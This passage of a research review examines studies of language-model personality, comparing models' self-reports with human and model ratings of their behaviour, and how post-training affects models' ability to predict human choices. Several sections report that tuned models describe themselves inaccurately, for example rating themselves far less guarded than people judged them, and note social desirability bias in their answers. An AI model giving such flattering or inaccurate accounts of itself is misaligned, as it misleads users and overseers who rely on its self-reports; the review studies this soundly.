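Self-reports also failed to predict how much people liked using the chatbot. The highest of the 25 correlations was 0.19. People's own ratings of the chatbot's personality correlated much more strongly with how much they liked using it, reaching 0.76 for conscientiousness in trip planning. But the comparison favours these ratings, because the same person rated both the chatbot's personality and the interaction. Someone who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything about it favourably. A better test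 would have used personality ratings from a second group of people who had only read the conversations.

### Model observers and a small human check

Huang and Hadfi replaced most of the human observers with models. They had GPT-4o play 100 fictional characters, each assigned a level from 1 to 6 on each of the Big Five traits. Another 15 agents played each character's relatives, friends and coworkers, and acted out five everyday scenes with it. Each character then filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire about itself, and the 15 agents filled in the same questionnaire about the character.

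The characters' self-reports correlated with their assigned levels at 0.93 to 0.97, so here too the self-reports were nearly copies of the prompt. The averaged observer ratings correlated with the assigned levels at 0.84 to 0.86 for four traits and 0.55 for openness. Openness may be hard to observe because much of it is private, such as imagination and a sense of beauty. Adding observers improved the ratings until there were about five to seven.

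To find out which source was closer to human judgement, Huang and Hadfi asked people to read five of a character's conversations and fill in the same questionnaire. They obtained 16 valid samples. These are the rank correlations for GPT-4o:

| Compared with human ratings | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | −0.25 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
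| Model observers | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Huang and Hadfi conclude that the observers align better with people than the self-reports do. Sixteen samples are very few for that conclusion, and the evidence for any single trait is weak. At that sample size, a correlation needs to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and the 95% interval around the 0.48 for openness runs from about 0 to 0.8. The conclusion may still be right, because the observers also came closer to people in most of the comparisons for two other models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B.

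The study's more interesting result is that the observers rated the characters 0.91 points more agreeable than the characters rated themselves, a gap of 1.07 standard deviations. A character named Ethan, who had the lowest possible level of agreeableness, gave himself 1.7, while the observers gave him 3.0. In the conversation that Huang and Hadfi print, he comes across as timid and hardly disagreeable, advising his mentor to avoid risks and apologizing for not being more helpful.

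Huang and Hadfi suspect that alignment training causes this gap, since it encourages models to act according to users' preferences. If so, post-training would limit how unpleasantly a model behaves but not how unpleasant it can rate itself. The idea is plausible, but they tested no base models, and the gap did not appear in Zou and colleagues' study, where disagreeable chatbots rated themselves as disagreeable (1.50) and people rated them similarly (1.69). The prompts may explain why the studies differ, because playing a chatbot with one extreme trait is simpler than playing a character with five traits of different strengths.

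### Questions written for language models

Both studies tested personalities assigned by a prompt. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras, instead compares models' default self-descriptions with their default behavior. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

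The 300 items covered 12 habits of language models. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed. One statement was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 items described a situation and offered four possible replies. In each of the 30 runs, every item had its own new conversation.

A factor analysis of the first 15 runs sorted 100 of the statements into five groups:

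- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user, structuring answers, showing engagement
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement
- **Guardedness:** caution, and refusing ambiguous requests
- **Boldness:** originality, confidence and opinions
- **Verbosity:** disclaimers, preambles and offers to do more

The questionnaire has excellent internal consistency. The same five groups appeared in the other 15 runs, and the models' scores in the two halves correlated at 0.965 or higher. Contreras had written the statements and the described situations to measure the same habits, but their rankings of the models were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07), which was a warning sign.

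To measure behaviour, he gave the models 20 ordinary user requests, four for each of the five groups of habits, and collected five answers to each request from every model, for a total of 2,500. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on all five groups, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every answer except those from their own developer's models.

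The table shows how well the three sources agreed on the differences between models. Reliability is an estimate of how well the human ratings would agree with a second set of ratings collected in the same way.

| Habit | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
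| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

Agreement between people and model judges averaged 0.51, so the models differed in ways that both could detect. The models' self-reports barely reflected those differences. The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which is too low for even a moderate overall match. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also rated itself less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded.

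### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in the human ratings could have hidden a real connection. If people's ratings are partly random, even a perfectly accurate self-report can't correlate with them at 1. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without the noise by dividing by the highest value the measures allow:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

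Here $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the self-report and $r_{yy}$ that of the human ratings. Contreras estimated $r_{yy}$ by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves, correlating the halves' averages across the 25 models, and adjusting for the smaller number of ratings in each half.

For verbosity, the two reliabilities were 0.994 and 0.31, so the highest observable correlation was √(0.994 × 0.31), or about 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of 0.71. A model's self-reported verbosity might therefore be fairly accurate, and disagreement among the raters might explain most of the gap between 0.40 and a perfect correlation.

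However, the 95% interval for the observed correlation of 0.40 is wide, from −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction that raises the estimate also widens the interval. Contreras calculates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity was also only weakly correlated with the number of words in a model's answers (0.12). If the self-reports do match people's ratings, the match probably reflects unrequested extras, such as disclaimers and offers of help, more than length.

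For guardedness, people's ratings were more reliable, so the ceiling was about 0.78. The same correction only changes −0.14 to −0.18, so noisy ratings can't explain this failure.

The choice of requests might have affected the result, because most of the 20 gave a model little reason to be cautious. On the four that Contreras chose for guardedness, self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.35, but this was not statistically significant and rests on few ratings. An earlier version of his analysis also reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it disappeared when he corrected a failure to reverse the scores of oppositely worded items. A larger set of requests that invite refusal would show whether models' self-reports of caution are accurate.

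### When model judges agree with self-reports

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with ratings by people, who rated a sample of the same answers. The difference between the correlations is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it would not be after correcting for testing five habits.

Contreras checked whether superficial features of the answers explained the match between the judges' ratings and the self-reports. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the match, which rose to 0.67. He suggests that training may have taught models a shared pattern for how a helpful assistant sounds. A model that describes itself in those terms would then also write answers that other models identify as helpful, while people look for something else. With only 25 models, he could not rule out the simpler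 explanation that all three sources measure the same thing with different amounts of error.

This possibility matters for earlier studies that used software instead of human raters, such as *RealBehavior*, which used a classifier. Model judges also showed a bias in Contreras's data. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

The training explanation is again untested, because every model in the study was already a chat assistant. Contreras's broader suggestion is also untested. It holds that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behavior match. This would fit the social desirability bias that other studies found in tuned models' answers.

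### The missing comparison of base and tuned models

No published study seems to have compared how people rate the personality of a base model and its RLHF-tuned version. Zou and colleagues used only GPT-4o, and Huang and Hadfi added tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Their results show that a tuned model's self-report can be a poor predictor of how people rate its personality, but not whether tuning made it a better or worse predictor.

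These studies also lack human ratings of people doing the same tasks. Zou and colleagues' participants rated GPT-4o chatbots as calm and mostly conscientious, but they might have rated a human travel agent the same way. Without that comparison, the ratings can't show how human-like a chatbot's perceived personality is.

The nearest substitute, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), compares the writing style of base and tuned models with that of human texts on six dimensions. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. Another base model, davinci-002, also did very well, especially on a dimension where most other models failed. The paper attributes this to davinci-002 having had no instruction tuning or RLHF, and no text from earlier language models in its training data. This result contrasts with the early questionnaire studies, in which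 tuned models looked more human-like. But people form impressions of personality from a text's content as well as its style, so style measurements can't replace human ratings.

The missing experiment would be hard to run because a base model does not reliably take turns in a conversation. A rater might recognize it at once, or describe an incoherent text as neurotic or careless. Researchers could have both models continue the same written dialogues, remove continuations that break off or change speaker, and mix the rest with continuations written by people. Several raters would need to judge each text without knowing its origin. However, removing the failed continuations would mean that the ratings described the base model only at its most coherent.

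The dialogues would also have to give all the writers the same role. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) generated 1,080 English conversations with GPT-5.2 and as many in Japanese. Even when GPT-5.2 was assigned no personality or style, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated it as more conscientious and less open in the English conversations when it played a salesperson or a customer than when it was just chatting. A base model that drifted into another role could therefore seem to have a different personality. A second model mostly agreed with Gemini's ratings, but Nagao and colleagues warn that this agreement does not make the scores equivalent to human judgements.

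### Models as raters of people

Models can also rate people's personalities. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 how far most people would agree with statements about 226 public figures, such as that Donald Trump is "extraverted, enthusiastic". They compared its answers with the average ratings of 600 people. The correlations ranged from 0.76 for openness to 0.87 for agreeableness. A single human rater's judgements correlated with the same averages at 0.56 to 0.66. ChatGPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.25 to 0.77.

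The model was predicting a reputation, which may differ from the person's actual personality, and it may have been repeating opinions about famous people, which its training text is full of. Judging strangers is a stricter test. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring*, seven commercial models scored people's Big Five traits from streams of thought and video diaries. The scores matched the people's self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the researchers did not compare the models with the participants' own friends or family.

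It is unclear whether post-training improves this ability, because these studies do not compare base and tuned versions of the same model. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) also tested three models, all of them tuned. The closest to such a comparison is an earlier study by Cao and Kosinski, *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*. They took the list of 12,288 numbers that GPT-3 uses to represent each public figure's name and trained a regression to predict the 600 people's ratings from those numbers, without asking GPT-3 any questions. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.70 to 0.80, nearly as well as ChatGPT-4's answers did later.

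GPT-3 already held much of the information. ChatGPT-4 could provide it when asked directly, and Cao and Kosinski attribute this to models' growing ability to follow instructions. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the regression was trained on human ratings that ChatGPT-4 was not given, and the two models differ in much more than tuning.

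## 2026: Whether post-training makes models better or worse at predicting people

Researchers have also directly compared how well base models and their tuned versions predict what a person will do next in an experiment. Two studies from 2024 suggested that RLHF makes models behave more like people, but base models mostly did better in the much larger comparisons of 2026.

### Two early results in favour of RLHF

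*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) tested the original GPT-3 davinci, an instruction-tuned version and an RLHF version on three language tasks: subject-verb agreement, judging whether a sentence is acceptable, and knowledge of events. The RLHF model's answers were the most human-like, even in their errors, and it was most uncertain where people's answers differed.

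In the agreement task described in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025), the model continues a fragment such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People often get this wrong when a plural noun separates a singular subject from its verb. Across nine kinds of sentence, the accuracy of text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, correlated with people's at 0.86, while davinci's correlated at −0.04. The RLHF model was more human-like because it made more of the mistakes people make. On fragments like the one above, it was right only 28% of the time, while davinci was right 97% of the time.

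With nine data points, the correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.97. The researchers call the results preliminary and attribute the difference to RLHF, but the two models also differ in pretraining and instruction tuning. The prompt gave instructions but no worked examples, which favors a tuned model. Davinci did worst on plural subjects followed by a relative clause, even when no singular noun intervened, so its low correlation may partly reflect trouble with the task.

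The other early result comes from *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), which tests models on seven psychology experiments. The tasks include pumping up a balloon that might burst, choosing between money now and more money later, and playing slot machines with unknown payouts. Ten measures describe each model's behavior, such as how much risk it takes. The preprint covers 35 models and the published version 40. In the preprint, models with RLHF were on average 11.7% closer to people across the ten measures.

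That figure compares two groups of models rather than matched pairs. The RLHF group includes GPT-4, while the other group mixes base models with instruction-tuned ones and contains at least nine versions of Llama 2 adapted to longer texts. The RLHF group also includes two Vicuna models, although their developers made them by fine-tuning Llama 2 on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Even the best-known models were unlike people on most measures. Llama 2 70B and its chat version earned the same score in the balloon task, but one took no risks and the other always risked everything.

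Coda-Forno and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. Their results therefore can't show whether a model assigns realistic probabilities to answers that only some people choose.

### Psych-201 and how it scores a prediction

Three of the four researchers behind CogBench later worked on a study that reached the opposite conclusion, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). The team assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments on topics such as learning, memory, gambling, moral dilemmas, economic games and grammar.

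Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one example, the participant is asked to press E if a word exists in English and R if it does not. The participant correctly accepts "bloodshed" but wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model that predicts people well has to assign some probability to such mistakes.

For each response, the researchers calculate the probability $p$ that the model, given the transcript so far, assigns to what the person actually did. The score is the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, averaged over all responses. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual response a probability of 100% would score 0.

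Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 people press E for a certain word. The table shows how three models would score.

| Model's probability for E | Score if the person presses E | Score if the person presses R | Average over 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The model that matches the human proportions does best. The model that assigns 99% probability to the answer most people gave still does worse than one that guesses.

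Binz and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on people whose data they had set aside, up to 100 per dataset. The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. The base model Qwen2.5-72B did best overall, with a score of 1.557, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 21% to what a person actually did. The tasks ranged from two-way choices to free word associations.

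### How large the effect is

Binz and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, whose standard form here is

$$d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{tuned}} - \bar{L}_{\text{base}}}{s}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is a model's average score in an experiment and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. A positive value means that post-training made the predictions worse. The average over experiments was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

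These effects are small, since psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time. But $s$ is large partly because some people and responses are much easier to predict than others, so a shift can be small by this standard and still be very regular, and the regularity is the more impressive result here.

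In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction tuning grew with each generation:

- Qwen2: 0.02
- Qwen2.5: 0.04
- Qwen3: 0.13
- Qwen3.5: 0.16

The researchers suggest that newer post-training methods push models further from human behaviour. But the base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the gap between base and tuned models could have widened without any tuned model becoming worse than its predecessor. The trend also comes from a single developer's models.

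The loss occurred in every area of psychology the researchers examined and was largest in reasoning and in the psychology of language. They suggest that base models pick up people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training.

The result for language tasks conflicts with what Contreras Kallens and colleagues found in much older models. The prompt format may also matter. In Psych-201, a base model sees many of the same person's earlier responses, so it can give a valid kind of answer by continuing the pattern. A short prompt with only instructions provides much less of a pattern to continue.

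### Whether tuned models are merely too confident

A tuned model could lose on this measure just by being too sure of itself, like the model that gives 99% in the table. Suppose post-training only exaggerated the base model's preferences, so that each option's probability became

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,k}} \qquad (k > 1)$$

With two options at 80% and 20%, a $k$ of 3 gives about 98% and 2%. The score gets worse, but the most likely option stays the same, so it would match the person's actual choice as often as before.

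Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence alone explains the gap, using the experiments with a fixed set of options. In these experiments, post-trained models were also less accurate than their base models, so post-training had changed which answers they rated most likely, not just their confidence. The researchers conclude that overconfidence cannot be the only cause. It could still account for much of the gap. Adjusting each post-trained model's temperature to best fit people's answers and comparing the scores again would show how much.

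The tuned models did even worse when the researchers used the chat format the models' developers intended, so the plain-text prompts in the main tests probably don't explain their worse results. Plain text could have favored the base models because it resembles their pretraining data.

### When tuned models predict people better

Post-training doesn't harm every kind of prediction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers. It correlated the probabilities the models gave to the permitted choices with what people chose.

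| Situation | Comparisons won by base model | Won by tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the games with several rounds, base models beat tuned models at predicting people by about 10 to 1 overall, but not in the first round. In bargaining, tuned models won the first round by 61 to 32, and base models won the later rounds by 82 to 4. Base models still won by about 5 to 1 overall when both models received the same format, whether plain text or chat.

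Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people should act and how they do act. In a one-shot game, people come fairly close to the textbook solution, and the tuned models' predictions were closer to that solution than the base models'. Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and build reputations, and raters may not approve of such behavior in an assistant's answers.

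The difference may be partly that a longer history simply gives a base model more text to work from, while a tuned model needs less help to understand the task. Base models depended heavily on format. When the researchers replaced a structured ending to the prompt with looser wording, the probability that base models assigned to permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

This is relevant to the personality studies, in which a model usually answers a single question about itself with no history. That is more like the first round of a game than the later rounds, so base models may do badly on questionnaires and still predict people well from a long transcript.

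Tuning can also help with tasks that involve no decisions. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) measured how closely models' representations of everyday concepts match people's. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a good match. In the few model families with checkpoints from several stages, supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved the match, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had less effect.

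### The effect of preference tuning alone

The comparisons of base and tuned models combine the effects of several stages of training. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead isolates the effect of preference tuning. It starts from the formula for preference tuning, which multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

If 30% of people answer a question thoroughly and 70% briefly, a model may already match these proportions before tuning. If people prefer to receive thorough answers, and the reward for these is higher by β, the tuned model will answer thoroughly about 54% of the time. It no longer matches how people answer because tuning has shifted it toward the answers they like to receive. A model that started at about 14% would end up close to the human 30%. Preference tuning therefore makes a model match people only if the rewards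 happen to correct exactly the model's errors.

To test this, the researchers trained small Qwen and Llama chat models on human-written answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange that other users had voted on. One version weighted all answers equally, and others gave more weight to popular answers. Stronger weighting made the model fit people's preferences better, but it lowered the probability the model gave to new human-written answers compared with equal weighting. Giving more weight to unpopular answers also lowered this probability, as did random weights in all 40 runs that used them. The uneven weighting itself therefore caused the drop, regardless of which answers people preferred.

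DPO gave similar results. When applied to models already fitted to human answers, it moved their answers away from people's in all four combinations of model and dataset. When applied to the ordinary chat models, it moved their answers closer to people's in three of the four, because the human-written answers in the preference pairs also taught the models how people write. In ordinary RLHF, raters usually compare answers written by a model, so this benefit would be missing.

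This is the most direct evidence on preference tuning, but it concerns DPO and the style and content of web answers. It doesn't show what would happen to personality scores.

### Information about the person

If personality affects what people do, knowing someone's traits might help a model predict that person. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. The effect on predictions ranged from slightly harmful (d = −0.02) to slightly helpful (d = 0.02). It was similarly small for base and tuned models, and it stayed small in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

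The result casts doubt on the common practice of describing a person to a model and treating its answers as that person's. It is weaker evidence about personality, because the researchers did not report the effect of questionnaire answers separately from the rest. The transcript also contains the person's earlier responses, which may already convey much of what the interview would add. Big Five scores are also weak predictors of any single action in people.

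### Training on human responses

Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur's developers created it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains that they used QLoRA, a method that uses less memory than full fine-tuning.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. Its predictions improved by an average d of 0.28 (95% interval roughly 0.08 to 0.48), about twice the loss from ordinary post-training. In *Centaur* (2024), the model also came closer to people than Llama did on all ten CogBench measures and performed about as well on general benchmarks. So the loss from ordinary post-training depends on what developers train for, and further training does not necessarily cause it.

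*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* argues that such results require a close look at the training data because, for example, a new gambling task may differ little from the many that Centaur was trained on. Good predictions alone also don't show that a model makes decisions the way people do.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar benefit for written answers. A classifier could almost perfectly tell the original chat models' answers from people's. Training directly on human answers made the two harder to tell apart and brought the average length and variety of the models' answers closer to people's. Asking the model to write like an ordinary forum user helped less, especially with variety.

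### What Psych-201 can and cannot say about personality

Psych-201 tests how well a model predicts people's behaviour in experiments and does not score the model's personality. The model continues a record of someone else's choices, so the result does not depend on how the model would describe itself. Of the four meanings of "human-like", this test measures agreement with something outside the questionnaire.

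The findings of Binz and colleagues neither confirm nor refute the early claim that RLHF brings personality scores closer to human norms, because a model can predict people well whatever its own personality profile. They do count against the broader idea that models with more post-training are generally better stand-ins for people.

Researchers could apply the same method to personality by turning people's completed questionnaires into transcripts, showing a model someone's first 60 answers, and calculating the probability it assigns to that person's actual next answer. Base and tuned models would face the same task, and a tuned model's tendency to describe itself favorably would matter less. To score well, a model would have to capture how people differ and how their answers relate to each other, as well as the human average.

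### Loss of diversity

A model that stands in for a population also has to reproduce the differences between people. Han and colleagues had already found that tuned models' questionnaire answers vary less than base models'. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) looked at variety in how models understand concepts.

They simulated populations by giving models many different personal descriptions or by raising the temperature. In one task, each simulated person was asked twice to name the colour they associated with a word. In a real population, answers vary more between people than within the same person. If the two kinds of variation are equal, the simulated population may consist of copies of one uncertain individual. The researchers' measure of the difference between them was 15.82 for people, and no model came near it.

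In the other task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The researchers estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same animal or politician. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The models' probabilities were mostly lower, and the models did not disagree more about politicians than about animals.

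Preference tuning lowered the diversity measure by about 0.5 in the colour task and 0.08 in the similarity task, with some exceptions in the Gemma models. The drop in the colour task is small compared with the human value of 15.82, so most of the models' shortfall on that task must have other causes.

The study also provides little evidence about human feedback or base models. Four of its five pairs consisted of a model that already had some fine-tuning and a version trained on AI preferences. The fifth consisted of base Llama 2 and its RLHF version, but the base model gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of the main results.

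*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares a base model with its tuned version. Both versions of Qwen3-14B answered 200 factual questions ten times each, and the researchers grouped answers with similar wording. The base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the tuned model 3.58. All ten of the tuned model's answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. On questions with a correct answer, some of this uniformity may come from the tuned model being right more often.

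### Training on text from people with known personalities

More human data does not automatically produce human-like personality scores. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained five versions of Llama 3 8B, one for each Big Five trait, on 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose trait scores were known. They used these versions to steer another model as it wrote replies in everyday conversations, producing 100,000 short dialogues that each showed a high or low level of one trait.

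The researchers then trained Llama 3 chat models on the dialogues, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO, with the reply showing the opposite level of the trait as the rejected answer in DPO. They compared these models with ones that were only instructed to show the trait. For the 70B model on the IPIP-NEO-120, training and instructions both raised the average score for high levels to 4.9. For low levels, training lowered the average to 1.2 and instructions lowered it to 1.4. Supervised fine-tuning also made the correlations between traits more like those in people.

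The researchers count more extreme scores as a success because they aimed to instil a trait. The original chat model was more typical of people, with scores on average 0.43 human standard deviations from the means that Kajonius and Johnson report for the same questionnaire. The version trained for high extraversion scored 5.0 on that trait, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the human mean. The training data simply labelled each author as high or low on a trait, so the models had no examples of the moderate levels that are most common in people.
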